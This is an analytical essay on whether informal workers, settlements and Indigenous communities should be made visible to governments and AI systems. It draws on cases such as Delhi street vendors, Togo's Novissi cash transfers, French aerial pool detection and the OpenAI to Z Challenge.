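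Street vendors in Delhi seem to draw similar distinctions. In *Problematizing Privacy and Surveillance from the Streets of Delhi*, a draft based on several years of fieldwork, Rattan (2025) found that vendors were generally comfortable with the government having their details. Many had been eager to enrol in Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. Rattan argues that they worry less about privacy as such than about what follows from being seen. It may bring recognition, which lets them claim a place to trade and protection from harassment, but it may also bring inspection, in which an official catches them breaking a rule and shuts down their livelihood.

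Police arrested the son of one vendor, Saroj, after a fight over space in the market. They kept his phone and offered to return it if he showed his Aadhaar card. The family refused, fearing that the police would use his details to implicate him in another crime, and eventually begged and bribed to get the phone back. Vendors readily use their Aadhaar cards to collect food rations.

Rattan does not present this as support for Western theories of privacy, and thinks theories built around the separate individual fit these vendors badly, since they share phones, bank accounts and payment codes with relatives and neighbours. One vegetable seller took payments through the account of a friend who had moved to Saudi Arabia. Software that treated each account as one person's business would misread many of these accounts. But the sharing has its own rules about who may use what, and contextual integrity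 can accommodate those rules more easily than a theory of individual control can.

A more serious difficulty is that powerful people often set the norms. In some trades, employers customarily write nothing down. In the Delhi markets, vendors pay the police and municipal officers a weekly bribe, and a record that exposed the bribes would break a well-established norm of silence. Such customs can fail Nissenbaum's test of purposes, but people disagree about purposes too. An immigration agency could argue that enforcing the law benefits everyone, including schools.

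The theory can't resolve that disagreement by itself, but it helps people see that they disagree about who should get the information and on what terms. Nissenbaum also wrote, in a passage Hartzog and Selinger quote, that violations call for a political response when they are systematic, self-interest drives them and the parties have "radically unequal power and wealth". Undocumented tenants and the agencies looking for them clearly meet the last condition. This is the strongest of the three privacy arguments because its supporters can object to a deportation list without defending the landlord.

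### Forbearance as informal welfare

Another defence of leaving people alone starts with the officials who enforce the law. The political scientist Alisha Holland studied street vending and squatting in Latin American cities and concluded that politicians often could enforce the law but choose not to. In *Forbearance*, Holland defines this practice as "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law" and argues that politicians use it to win votes as well as to collect payoffs. Observers who see police ignore a row of unlicensed stalls often assume instead that the state is too weak or too corrupt to clear them.

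Not enforcing the law against informal communities works as a kind of welfare. Holland's *Forbearance as Redistribution* describes how, where social programmes are small or miss the people who need them, a government can help poor families by letting them stay on land they don't own or sell on a pavement without a licence. Holland's *Voting for Forbearance* (2015) adds that poor voters have good reason to reward this, because leaving a settlement standing is a more believable sign of a politician's sympathies than a promise of social spending. Vendors from São Paulo to Tunis make a similar case in Holland's *Why all the illegal street vending*, arguing that they should be allowed to work until governments can offer them real jobs.

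Detailed records could make such leniency harder. A mayor who receives a computer-generated list of 4,000 unlicensed stalls may have to explain to an auditor, a court or the shopkeepers' association why the city has done nothing about them. If software also issues the fines, officers on the street can't choose to overlook a violation. Leaders can be lenient openly, as President Magufuli was on Tanzanian television in 2016, but that takes more courage when landowners and shopkeepers want the law enforced.

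Unwritten leniency also invites bribery, as Rattan's fieldwork shows. Municipal officers came through the main market three or four times a day, and vendors without secure papers packed up and ran. In 2011 the High Court of Delhi allowed vendors to keep trading temporarily if they could prove they already traded there. The main proof it accepted was a series of tickets for confiscated goods. Vendors told Rattan that officials then began writing "unauthorized" on the tickets instead of names. One vendor believed they did this to keep the bribes coming. If so, leaving violations unrecorded benefited the officials and deprived the vendors of evidence.

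However, better paperwork has not solved the problem. India's Street Vendors Act of 2014 gave vendors a legal right to trade and required a survey to allot spaces, but Rattan found that evictions, confiscations and bribes continued a decade later. Some vendors took out government loans they considered a burden because the loans came with a certificate bearing the prime minister's photograph. They hoped the certificate would prove their right to be there. A video then circulated of a municipal officer beating and evicting a vendor who had this certificate.

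Forbearance has other weaknesses. It is revocable by definition, so a new mayor can end it quickly. Holland accepts that it perpetuates exclusion even as it supports people whom governments have failed. In an interview with PAW, Princeton's alumni magazine, Holland pointed out that the rich benefit from it too, for example when officials ignore unpaid taxes.

A narrower argument about enforcement still holds. Governments have a poor reason to start punishing violations if all that has changed is that software made them easy to find, especially if nothing will replace the income or housing that people lose. This doesn't justify keeping vendors off every record. A licence is better than unofficial tolerance where the police will honour it, though in Delhi they often didn't.

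### Mistakes that are hard to undo

If nobody can be sure how officials will use a record, it matters whether a mistake can be corrected later. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 paper by Alston and Carugati, argues that mistakes that expose too much last longer than mistakes that keep too much private. They use "opacity" to mean how far people in practice escape the state's view at a given time. They don't say how much opacity is right, and they accept that a government needs some view of its citizens to tax and protect them.

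One argument for leaving these communities hard to find is that courts and legislatures err in both directions, and too little privacy protection is harder to correct than too much. If a court protects privacy too strongly, the government can usually resume collecting data later, but if it protects privacy too weakly, agencies build up records that a later ruling seldom makes them delete. Corrections also come late, after officials have used the data against people. They can be incomplete as well, because a rule that binds one agency may not bind another with access to the same database.

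Their main example is the American government's collection of telephone records. Congress passed the law behind it in October 2001, and by 2006 agencies were using the law to collect call records in bulk. The public found out in 2013, and Congress restricted the programme in June 2015 but left the existing records in place. The narrower system that replaced it still produced more than 434 million records in 2018.

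Alston and Carugati think the problem is getting worse because new ways of observing people are appearing faster and faster. Suppose, for example, that corrections restore two points of opacity a year, while new tools remove one point in the first year and half a point more each year after that. Corrections keep up through the third year. In the fourth, the tools remove 2.5 points, so opacity falls, and it falls faster every year after that.

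That result holds only if corrections never speed up. Alston and Carugati support it with a series of American cases but do not measure opacity. Some of their cases also show the public eventually responding. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, has installed about 90,000 licence plate readers across the United States. Some cities have since refused or removed them, and in March 2026 Oregon brought in the first comprehensive state law on their use. Alston and Carugati see this as evidence that democracies can respond, but usually years late.

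Even without the claim about acceleration, officials have a reason to wait, because a mistaken record is usually harder to undo than a mistaken delay. A city that is unsure whether to map its unlicensed kitchens can still make the map next year, but once the police, the tax office and a contractor have copies, the city will struggle to get them all back. Waiting can also do permanent harm, though, to a child working in a brick kiln this year or a family whose settlement is missing from the flood maps. The case for delay is therefore much weaker when someone needs help now than when the benefits of a record are vague or distant.

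Alston and Carugati propose open democratic debate as the remedy, and they accept extensive visibility as legitimate if the public chooses it after deliberating. But many of the people with the most to lose, such as undocumented residents, cannot vote. Under this argument, an electorate that deliberated first could legitimately choose to expose them.

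## The case for making informal activity visible

Being absent from official records helps the Dar es Salaam cook avoid the tax inspector. It also keeps her from a bank that might lend her money for a second stove, and from a government that wants to send money to poor households. Because of losses like these, some advocates of visibility want institutions to see informal people in order to serve them. Others mainly want the law to apply equally to a street cook, a restaurant chain and a villa owner. The two groups often support the same registers and software for different reasons.

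### Houses that cannot secure a loan

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto (2001) argues in *The Mystery of Capital* that poor people own a great deal but can do little with it. His institute in Lima valued these assets, which he calls "dead capital", at $9.3 trillion across developing and former communist countries. A family can live in an untitled house, but a bank is unlikely to accept it as security for a loan because the bank can't check who owns it or whether anyone else has a claim to it. In one of his examples, described in a profile in the magazine strategy+business, builders in Cairo paid off officials, added floors to the roofs of public housing blocks and sold the flats. Anyone walking past could see the flats, but no public record showed that they existed, so their owners couldn't get a mortgage.

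De Soto's remedy is the opposite of practical obscurity. In the nineteenth century, he writes, Western politicians and judges gathered facts about property that were scattered across local ledgers and oral testimony into one system. The U.S. Supreme Court saw compiling scattered records as a threat to privacy, but de Soto thinks it made large-scale credit possible, because a stranger could now trust a title. He accepts that owners "lost their anonymity" and that authorities could then fine them, put liens on their property or cut off services. But he thinks people need something to lose before strangers will do business with them.

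A review of the book in the journal Environment & Urbanization faults him for ignoring forty years of research on informal settlements, much of it by fellow Peruvians. A land dispute in Buenos Aires later gave economists an unusually good way to test his claim about loans.

In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied a piece of wasteland on the city's outskirts and divided it into ordinary plots. They thought the state owned it, but it consisted of thirteen privately owned tracts. Three years later the provincial legislature passed a law to buy the owners out and give the squatters title. Eight owners accepted the money and five went to court for more. Families on the eight owners' land began to receive titles in 1989. One lawsuit ended in 1998, and the families on that tract received titles too. Those on the other four tracts were still waiting more than a decade later.

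*Property Rights for the Poor* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2010) treats the allocation of titles as close to a lottery. The squatters had chosen their plots before anyone knew there would be a law, and they had no influence over which owners would sue. The plots were next to each other and nearly identical. Later differences between families were therefore probably due to the titles, rather than to richer or more determined families getting them.

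Titled families invested much more in their houses. About 70 per cent had good walls, against 50 per cent of untitled families, and a team of architects rated the general state of their houses 37 per cent higher. Titled households were also smaller, averaging 5.11 members, against 6.06 in untitled ones. Among children whose families received titles in 1989, 53 per cent finished secondary school, twice the rate in the untitled group, though this estimate is statistically much weaker than the ones for housing.

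The titles did little to improve access to credit. Titled families were no more likely than untitled families to have a bank account, a credit card or an ordinary loan. Only 4 per cent of those with titles from 1989 had ever had a mortgage. Incomes didn't differ either, and 94 per cent of all the households were still below the official poverty line. Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest that Argentine banks wanted borrowers with steady formal jobs and high wages, and that evicting a defaulter might cost more than the plot was worth. Families may also have been unwilling to risk their homes by borrowing for a business.

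De Soto was largely wrong here about loans but right that formal ownership helps poor people. The experiment provides less evidence about visibility than his supporters might hope, because the government already knew about both groups of families and had passed a law about their land. The families who got formal ownership gained a legal guarantee, which a city would not have given them by merely putting their houses on a map.

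The guarantee didn't always last, either. For *The Deregularization of Land Titles* (2016), the same two economists surveyed 368 plots in 2010, between 12 and 21 years after the families had been offered titles. Ownership had changed in 136 cases, mostly through death, divorce or sale, and in 106 of these, or 28.8 per cent of all the plots, the legal owner was no longer the real one. This was probably because lawyers and fees cost too much for land worth so little. One resident, Griselda, lived on a plot still registered to her dead mother-in-law. She had separated from her violent husband, but they couldn't afford a divorce or a legal division of the plot, so he lived in a room at the back and still sometimes hit her.

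### What the labour organisation recommends

Governments, employers and unions have endorsed a broader version of the same idea. The ILO's *Recommendation concerning the Transition from the Informal to the Formal Economy* (2015), known as Recommendation 204, is a non-binding call for states to bring informal workers and businesses into the formal economy while preserving their livelihoods. It passed by 484 votes to 1, with five abstentions, according to Northeastern University's *ILO Adopts Historic Labor Standard to Advance Formal Economies* (2015).

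Much of the text is about what states should provide to people in the informal economy, including social security, maternity protection, a minimum wage, cheaper and quicker registration, simpler taxes for small businesses, and a way to win recognition of property they already hold. Domestic workers, one of the largest informal groups, have campaigned for these measures. The International Domestic Workers Federation's *Our Struggle Pays Off* (2025) called a further resolution on informality at the ILO's 2025 conference "promising".

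Under the recommendation, states should also punish people who deliberately leave the formal economy to evade taxes or labour law. It describes its overall policy as "a balanced approach combining incentives with compliance measures". One clause calls for cooperation between tax authorities, labour inspectorates and "migration bodies", among others, without limiting what information they may share about a worker. A cleaner without legal status could gain a pension under the recommendation but also be reported to migration authorities and lose her home.

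### Finding people in order to pay them

Novissi, Togo's emergency cash programme during the pandemic, is the clearest case of a government using AI to find poor people in order to help them. It began with residents of the area around the capital, Lomé. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes how the government then extended it to the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons (small local districts). Applicants registered with a SIM card, and a model used the card's past call records to estimate how much each applicant normally spent per day. According to *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024), the approach also used satellite data.

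The government ran the extended programme with the charity GiveDirectly. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that the programme paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021. Applicants answered a few questions by text on their phones, and those who qualified received five monthly payments by mobile money, so no official had to visit them.

*Poverty Mapping* uses a measure called AUC to evaluate how well the phone model chose people. AUC is the chance that a method will rank a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. In rural Togo, the phone model scored 0.70, compared with 0.64 for choosing people by the prefecture they lived in and 0.59 for choosing them by canton, a smaller area.

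The model also reduced exclusion errors, where a programme misses poor people it should have paid, by 4 to 21 per cent compared with choosing by area. For example, if choosing by area had missed 500 of every 1,000 poor people, the phone model would have missed 395 to 480. That is a real improvement, but many poor people would still have received nothing.

Later evaluations found further gaps. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* reports that the phone model was more accurate in some regions of Togo than in others. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) reports that a similar method, tried on an Afghan anti-poverty programme, identified the poorest households nearly as accurately as surveys of their possessions or spending did, but only among households that owned a phone. In Togo, people without access to a phone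 could not receive the money.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) calculates that cash transfers in Togo would cost 18 per cent more if officials set the amounts using satellite images instead of household surveys. Using both would cost 6 per cent less than using surveys alone. The surveys themselves also cost money.

Novissi supports the claim that institutions don't serve people they can't see, since people without phone records got no payment. A mistake could leave a poor family without money it badly needed, which is serious in a pandemic, but nobody lost a home or a job because the model had judged them poor.

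### One law for everyone

Advocates of equal enforcement argue first that informal work harms people who already comply. Suppose two firms bid to clean an office. Each needs €10,000 a month for wages, and social contributions add another €2,500. If one firm keeps its cleaners off the books, it can bid €2,500 less without being any better at cleaning. The honest firm may lose the contract, and its workers may lose jobs that came with sick pay. Recommendation 204 also lists damage to "fair competition" among the effects of informality.

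The argument about taxes is similar. When some people don't pay, others pay more or get worse services, and neighbours with identical houses can owe different amounts because only one of them filled in the form. This is a good reason to find an undeclared villa, but a weaker reason to find the cook, who may earn so little that she would owe almost nothing if she registered.

More is at stake in immigration law, because elected legislatures decide who may live and work in a country, and voters who dislike the rules can elect someone else. On this view, officials who could find people without legal status but decline to look are replacing the voters' judgement with their own. People who have waited years abroad for a visa may also feel cheated. Even if forbearance does some good, it looks on this view like a privilege that officials grant and can withdraw.

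The democratic argument is serious and doesn't depend on hostility to immigrants, but it justifies less than its supporters sometimes claim. Legislatures also pass laws about who may see tax, school and health records, and an agency that bypasses those laws to find people isn't upholding the rule of law either. Germany's customs authority, which looks for undeclared work, has met such limits. Holubová and Bors (2022), in *Subgroup on alert mechanisms to identify undeclared work at an early stage*, report that it was seeking a new legal basis before it could combine the data it wanted. Equal enforcement also affects people very unequally, because someone the state deports may lose everything she has built up in the country, while someone who pays a tax bill still has a house.

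The two camps agree most about exploitation. Employers can easily withhold unrecorded wages, and Recommendation 204 calls for labour inspection in every informal workplace "in order to protect workers". The problem also affects registered firms. *Detecting Labor Tax Evasion Using Administrative Data and Machine-Learning Techniques*, a brief from the Latvian research institute BICEPS, estimates that about 30 per cent of the country's firms probably under-reported the wages of at least some employees between 2013 and 2020. Where pensions and sick pay depend on declared wages, those employees will lose money for years afterwards.

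### Swimming pools from the air

In France, a private pool raises the property tax on a house, and many owners had never declared theirs. The tax authority, the DGFiP, set out to find these pools with a project called Foncier innovant ("innovative property tax"). According to the DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, software traces the outlines of pools and buildings in public aerial photographs, and a second program compares them with what owners have declared. An official checks each mismatch before the owner gets a letter.

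A trial in nine French departments (administrative districts) added 20,356 pools to the tax rolls for 2022. It raised nearly €10 million, about €480 a pool, and more than half of that was tax owed for earlier years. Over 94 per cent of owners agreed that their pool was taxable.

The software alone was far less accurate. A 2025 report to France's National Assembly cites the tax authority's estimate that more than 60 per cent of automatic detections were false. The program mistook farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools, and sometimes assigned a pool to a neighbour whose house was closer to it than the owner's. The authority deliberately accepted these errors because a stricter setting would have missed real pools and officials could discard the mistakes. The high error rate did little harm because someone checked every flag before acting on it.

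By June 2023 the authority had contacted more than 120,000 owners across mainland France. It expected about €40 million in extra revenue, roughly the cost of the whole project (€35 million, according to the report). One deputy, in a question to the Assemblée nationale, praised the aim of tax fairness but called the trial unconvincing. The report is more favourable, though it notes that some owners had acted in good faith because installers had told them their pool wouldn't be taxable.

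Few people would feel that the state had wronged a family by taxing its swimming pool, because a pool is a fairly good sign that a household has money. But since 2024 the authority has been extending the project beyond pools, a third of the departments at a time, to every building that owners have failed to declare or declared wrongly. That includes an extra room that a family has built behind its house for a grandmother, which is not a good sign of wealth.

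### Employers who hide their staff

Labour inspectorates have used similar tools on companies. Since 2015, Belgium's social inspectors have used a program called MiningWatch to look for fraud in construction, cleaning, and hotels and catering. An inspector picks a region and a type of offence, and the program sorts companies into four levels of risk. One offence is temporary lay-off fraud, in which a firm reports staff as laid off while they keep working. According to European Platform Undeclared Work's *MiningWatch, Belgium* (2023), whose information dates from 2017, inspectors found this fraud in about half of the construction firms that the program rated as higher-risk for it. Early predictions were that this share would rise from 16 to 45 per cent.

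MiningWatch played a smaller part in daily work than those figures might suggest. About 70 per cent of investigations followed complaints or requests from prosecutors and other inspectors. For 2016 the inspectorate wanted its staff to base 30 per cent of the rest on MiningWatch, or about 9 per cent of all investigations.

Greece scores companies more transparently. Analysts turn each warning sign into a weighted rule, and the weights add up to a company's risk. Local inspectors can then add what they know about the company before anyone visits. Holubová and Bors list typical warning signs from across Europe, such as a turnover too large for the number of registered staff, or many contracts of less than four hours a week. In Latvia, BICEPS found that machine learning could raise the success rate of tax audits by up to 35 per cent.

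These programs depend on companies having left some record. Holubová and Bors report that Lithuania's version worked for hotels and restaurants but not for construction, partly because inspectors often knew the address of a builder's office but not of the building site. A contractor who has registered nothing is even harder to rank. The programs therefore find hidden workers at firms that have records, but do little to expose people who work for themselves, like the cook.

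Owners and employers are also the people these projects are meant to charge, rather than the swimmer's child or the cleaner. But an inspector who visits a kitchen to check the employer will also meet the dishwashers, and what happens to them depends on whether the inspectorate shares what it finds with anyone else.

### Promised benefits and easy targets

Critics doubt that the benefits will arrive. A government can compile a register much faster than it can build clinics, and it can use the register for fines at once. The Delhi vendors who took out loans to get an official certificate still faced eviction, and some families in Buenos Aires couldn't afford to stay on the record that protected them. Advocates of inclusion can answer that bad programmes are no reason to reject good ones, and that Novissi delivered its benefit within months of collecting the data. That is a fair reply for cash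 transfers, but it doesn't help much with a register whose benefits depend on a future budget, so a vendor has good reason to ask for the licence before she gives her address.

A second objection is that automated enforcement will come to focus on poor people because they are easiest to detect. Street stalls are in plain view and phone payments leave a record, whereas a rich person's undeclared income may sit in a foreign company that no aerial photograph can show. A speaker at a finance committee meeting of the Assemblée nationale cited national auditors' figures showing that data matching had produced 44 per cent of French tax checks but less than 14 per cent of the tax and penalties assessed.

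These figures suggest that data matching finds many small debts and few large ones. They don't show that the debtors were poor, and the pool owners' debts were small too. Supporters can also reply that officials choose what to look for, as the French did when they began with pools and the Belgians when they chose employers. But those choices can change once the software exists, as the French extension shows. The same penalty is also harder on poorer households. The €150 fine for failing to declare a building is a week's food for someone who couldn't afford a pool.

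Advocates of equal enforcement have a stronger case on exploitation, since leaving every informal workplace alone would also shield abusive employers. But it matters whether they prioritise employers or workers as targets. In a 2025 survey presented to the Assemblée nationale, French respondents judged undeclared work much less severely when an employee was responsible. A programme that goes after employers and lets workers recover their pay can satisfy both advocates and opponents of equal enforcement, but one that also reports the workers satisfies only the advocates.

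### Trust

The camps disagree about what happens after people have come forward. Novissi worked because applicants registered themselves, with their own SIM cards, and expected money in return. If the government later used the same phone records to find unlicensed traders, it might collect some tax from them once. But in the next emergency, many traders would not register, and the government would have to choose recipients by district again and miss more of the poor.

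Someone who cares only about equal enforcement could accept that loss, since tax officials didn't need pool owners to trust them and Belgian inspectors don't need the trust of a builder who is cheating. But inspectors do need workers to trust them, because workers' complaints bring them cases that no program would find. Poland's labour inspectorate told Holubová and Bors that mistrust between companies, individuals and the state was already hindering its efforts to collect data. A dishwasher who hasn't been paid will complain to an inspector only if she believes the inspector won't pass her name to the immigration police.

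## The case for letting communities decide what is recorded about them

The unpaid dishwasher wants a labour inspector to know where she works, but she doesn't want the immigration police to know. Advocates of community control think the important question is who decides. In their view, a group may show itself to some institutions and hide from others, choose what those institutions record, and change its mind later. Contextual integrity also distinguishes between recipients, but it leaves the judgement to whoever applies the theory rather than to the community.

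### CARE and prior consent

Indigenous peoples have developed this idea in the most detail. Participants in a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted the CARE principles for Indigenous data in November 2018, according to ELOKA, a data service for Arctic communities. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) explains that the alliance published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds the question of who gains or loses when scientists make data easy to find.

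Suppose an analyst has satellite images of a river basin and plans to publish a map of its Indigenous villages, gardens and fishing camps. The four principles would change the work in different ways:

- Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should be able to "derive benefit from the data", in the wording of the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*. The analyst would ask the villages what they need a map for, and might end up mapping illegal logging instead.
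- Authority to control covers how lands, territories and even "geographical indicators" appear in data, as *Indigenous Data Governance* sets out. If the villages wanted the fishing camps left off, the analyst would leave them off.
- Responsibility requires people who work with the data to share how it supports Indigenous self-determination. The analyst would report back in a language the villagers use and teach some of them to maintain the map.
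- Ethics covers harm, justice and future use. The analyst would have to consider what a mining company could do with the file in ten years, and perhaps not release it.

Free, prior and informed consent is the procedure that goes with these principles. Consent is free if nobody pressures the villages, prior if the analyst asks before starting, and informed if the villages know who will get the map and what could go wrong. The villages must also be able to refuse.

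The legal basis for requiring a community's consent is weaker than advocates sometimes suggest. *Unpacking OpenAI's Amazonian Archaeology Initiative* (Regattieri, 2025) describes such consent as a legal safeguard codified in the ILO's Convention 169. The convention obliges governments to consult Indigenous peoples about laws and administrative decisions that may affect them directly, and to aim for agreement. It does not give Indigenous peoples a general veto, and it has no rule about private companies analysing pictures.

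### Residents who count themselves

Organised slum residents reached a similar position by a more practical route. In 1985, as India's Supreme Court allowed Bombay (now Mumbai) to remove people living on its pavements, women who lived there and a local charity, SPARC, surveyed about 6,000 households and published the results as *We, the Invisible*. The federations behind this work later helped found Slum Dwellers International (SDI), a network of residents' groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America that still uses the method.

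Its best-known early success was along Mumbai's railway lines, where thousands of families lived so close to the tracks that trains had to slow down to pass them. The government wanted to clear the land for a rail project with World Bank funding. *Beyond Evictions in a Global City* (2002), by Patel, d'Cruz and Burra, who all worked with SPARC, describes how residents numbered the huts, mapped them and went door to door with a questionnaire. They then brought the draft register back to the settlement, where neighbours could correct it. Families formed groups of about fifty that would move together.

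The public check is useful because neighbours know who lives in each hut. They can catch both a family the survey missed and an outsider who has put up a shack to claim a flat. Officials get a list they can rely on, and the residents' federation keeps its own copy to check any official count against.

About 60,000 people moved without force, some to permanent flats and others to temporary housing first. Pavement and trackside families had usually got nothing when the city demolished their homes. But the families who moved had unusual leverage, because the railway needed their land and the World Bank had rules about resettlement. A settlement that nobody needs to move could produce an equally good register and get nothing for it.

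### The OpenAI to Z Challenge

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) invited the public to use its models to find "possibly hidden" archaeological sites in the Amazon, mainly in Brazil. Entrants could combine satellite images, colonial diaries, Indigenous oral maps and lidar, a laser scan that can show the shape of the ground under trees. The optional tasks in OpenAI's *Checkpoints* included finding at least five candidate sites, with coordinates that a second run of the program would reproduce to within 50 metres. The prizes totalled $400,000, including $250,000 for the winner.

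The scoring rubric gave 20 points each for depth of evidence, clarity, reproducibility, novelty and presentation, but none for the agreement of people who lived nearby. Entrants were to pick a site before proposing a survey "with local partners". Each entry also had to rest on sources that anyone could open. Strangers could therefore easily retrace a good entry, which is desirable under FAIR but hazardous under CARE.

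SAB (2025), the professional society of Brazilian archaeologists, objected in a letter eleven days after the contest's launch. Brazil regulates archaeological research through its heritage agency, IPHAN, and SAB saw no sign that IPHAN knew of the contest. The organisers had not mentioned consulting local communities, which SAB believes Convention 169 requires even for the use of remote-sensing images. The announced jury had no Amazon specialist and nobody from the communities. SAB warned that using data about threatened territories without consent could irreversibly harm the people there. *Where should archaeologists dig next?* (Ravindranath, 2025) reports that Brazil's Indigenous ministry demanded that OpenAI halt the contest until it clarified its aims.

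OpenAI told Ravindranath that it was following local laws and engaging with local institutions, and that entrants used only data that was already public. The archaeologist Sarah Parcak, a judge, added that the datasets offered left out areas known to contain uncontacted Indigenous groups.

Parcak's answer only partly deals with the gravest danger, because *Checkpoints* told entrants they could use any public resource, and nobody can leave out an inhabited area that outsiders don't know is inhabited. OpenAI's answer is weaker, because the list of places was new even though the images were public. The winning team picked out 67 patches of forest, each about a square mile. Many are near water, where people in the Amazon also live today. The team had no plans to visit and promised to think carefully before doing anything that might disturb people there.

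The critics object to the risk and the lack of consultation, but do not identify a known injury to a particular village. Regattieri also argues that OpenAI was really testing its models for industries such as mining, but offers no evidence from inside the company. Bonin (2026), in *MPF decide investigada dona do ChatGPT por ‘caça ao tesouro’ na Amazônia*, reported in July that Brazil's federal prosecutors had decided to investigate OpenAI.

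Objectors weren't asking archaeologists to stay out of the forest. Regattieri contrasts the contest with Amazônia Revelada, a project that also uses lidar but has formal partnerships with communities and recognition from IPHAN. It has identified more than 60 sites, according to IPAM's *Discover to protect* (2025), and Brazilian law requires the authorities to protect such places. Taking part can also help communities because a site can prove that a people lived somewhere when written documents suggest otherwise, according to an archaeologist quoted by the news outlet Brasil de Fato. A village may therefore want IPHAN to know exactly where its ancestors' earthworks are but not want a stranger competing for a prize to publish the coordinates.

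### Trust that grows in steps

Informal charities find it harder to choose who sees them, because donors want proof that a group is real. *AMINA* (Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 people from 17 charities run by Iranian immigrants in North America and Europe. Six of the charities were unregistered. One organiser gave up on registering after a lawyer warned that the requirements would become stricter once the word "Iran" was on the file. Unregistered groups miss out on fee waivers, donation matching and most charity directories.

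Some of these groups deliberately keep a low profile because critics of the Iranian government have accused charities, in online posts, of funding it. Yet the groups also want supporters to find them. One organiser, whose group had installed drinking water systems in remote villages, wondered how the group could make its work more visible to AI.

The researchers designed an AI assistant, AMINA, that would list unregistered charities alongside registered ones and let people who know a group vouch for it. They also propose "graduated trust", in which a new group would start with only a public profile. After the community had endorsed it over a sustained period, the group could process donations through the platform and, later, accept larger ones. Software would refer suspicious patterns to reviewers from the community.

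A patient fraudster could follow the same path by getting friends to vouch for a fake charity, running a few small honest campaigns and waiting for the limit to rise. Mokhberi and colleagues admit that such safeguards can soften the trade-off, "though never dissolve" it. High thresholds shut out the groups the tool is meant for, and low ones shift the risk to donors.

Building trust also requires records. Donors want receipts, photographs and evidence of who received the money, but one participant doubted that volunteers would feel safe entering details of Afghans at risk of deportation from Iran. Graduated trust is still only a proposal. The seven people who tried AMINA used a mock-up with scripted answers, and nobody has tested whether graduated trust would keep out fraud.

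### When consultation becomes paperwork

A government can ask a community what it wants and still learn very little. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) calls this the "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has written down, and it chooses the categories before the consultation begins. The objections that would restrict the agency most, such as a demand not to use a system at all, don't fit those categories. The record therefore omits them but still shows that the agency complied with its duty to consult.

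Pandey and Saxena base their argument on 22 documents about three American cases. In one, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county cited six meetings as evidence that community engagement was a priority. Its own evaluation lists staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge among the people it consulted, but no families whose records go into the scores. Elsewhere, some parents objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but Pandey and Saxena found no trace of that objection in the official documents.

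In 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told Detroit's city council that the city was using racially biased facial recognition against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council had turned a charge of racism into just another preference about public safety.

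Their reading is persuasive about Allegheny County, where the people most affected were missing. It is less persuasive about Detroit, because a council can understand an objection and still vote against it, and the crime victims were residents too. Documents are better evidence of how officials described a decision than of why they made it.

Oakland, California, came closer to giving residents real influence. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that helped: a power to refuse established in law beforehand, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reports. But a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents from the commission, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff.

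Mumbai's trackside residents had some of the same advantages. They wrote their own questions before officials could settle the categories, and they held land that the railway wanted.

### Who speaks, and for whom

Asking communities for consent requires a list of whom to ask, so they have to be visible enough to get onto it before they can control anything else. Whoever draws up the list has much of the power. Barbosa (2026) reports in *Funai revê posição adotada no governo Bolsonaro e pede suspensão da licença* that Brazil's Indigenous agency, Funai, now wants authorities to suspend the licence of the Belo Sun mining project and assess 20 communities that the licensing process ignored. Funai had accepted their exclusion under the previous government.

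Self-counting moves that power closer to the residents but doesn't remove it. In 2004, shopkeepers affected by the road-building part of the Mumbai transport project complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel about their resettlement, and the panel upheld many of their complaints. SPARC, which began as the pavement dwellers' ally, was by then also doing surveys for the project. A family that a residents' committee leaves out, perhaps because the family rents from a committee member, may find the committee harder to challenge than a distant ministry.

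Groups can also protect themselves in ways that disadvantage some members. One of the Iranian charities usually asks women who wear headscarves, including its president, to stay away from events and social media so that nobody thinks the group supports the Iranian state. This may be prudent, but it protects the whole group by excluding the religious women.

Community control is easier to defend if it has a limit. A community's refusal can be a good reason for outsiders not to compile a record of the group, but it should not stop a member from reporting what someone has done to her. Without that limit, community control would have the same weakness as group privacy, and an employer could use it to keep inspectors out.

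### People who never meet

Undocumented cleaners in a large city work alone in thousands of houses and may not share a language. Anyone who wanted to consult them all would first have to compile a list of them, which is the record they most fear. A union or workers' centre can decide what happens to its own members' records, but it can't consent on behalf of a cleaner who has never heard of it.

The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* extends the principles to marginalised communities in general. Two of them work well in this wider setting, since an analyst can consider benefit and harm without anyone's permission. Authority to control is hard to apply to scattered workers because they have no body to exercise it. The analyst would end up deciding what the community wants, which the principle was meant to prevent.

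Uncontacted peoples are an extreme case of the same problem, because visiting them to ask for consent could expose them to a fatal disease. Their silence has to count as refusal. The same default makes sense for a map of where undocumented people work, although it will sometimes block research that would have helped them. It need not block programmes like Togo's cash payments, where people could decide for themselves whether to apply.

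### Pictures that are already public

In November 2026 a Google AI researcher, Pietro Miotti, announced that AI agents had found an unreported Maya site in public NASA lidar data. The process, from the first idea to a reply from the Mexican government, took less than 72 hours. *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that archaeologists already knew about the site, though it was missing from the government's database. The search had no organiser that a ministry could have complained to in advance. Someone could search for inhabited places in much the same way.

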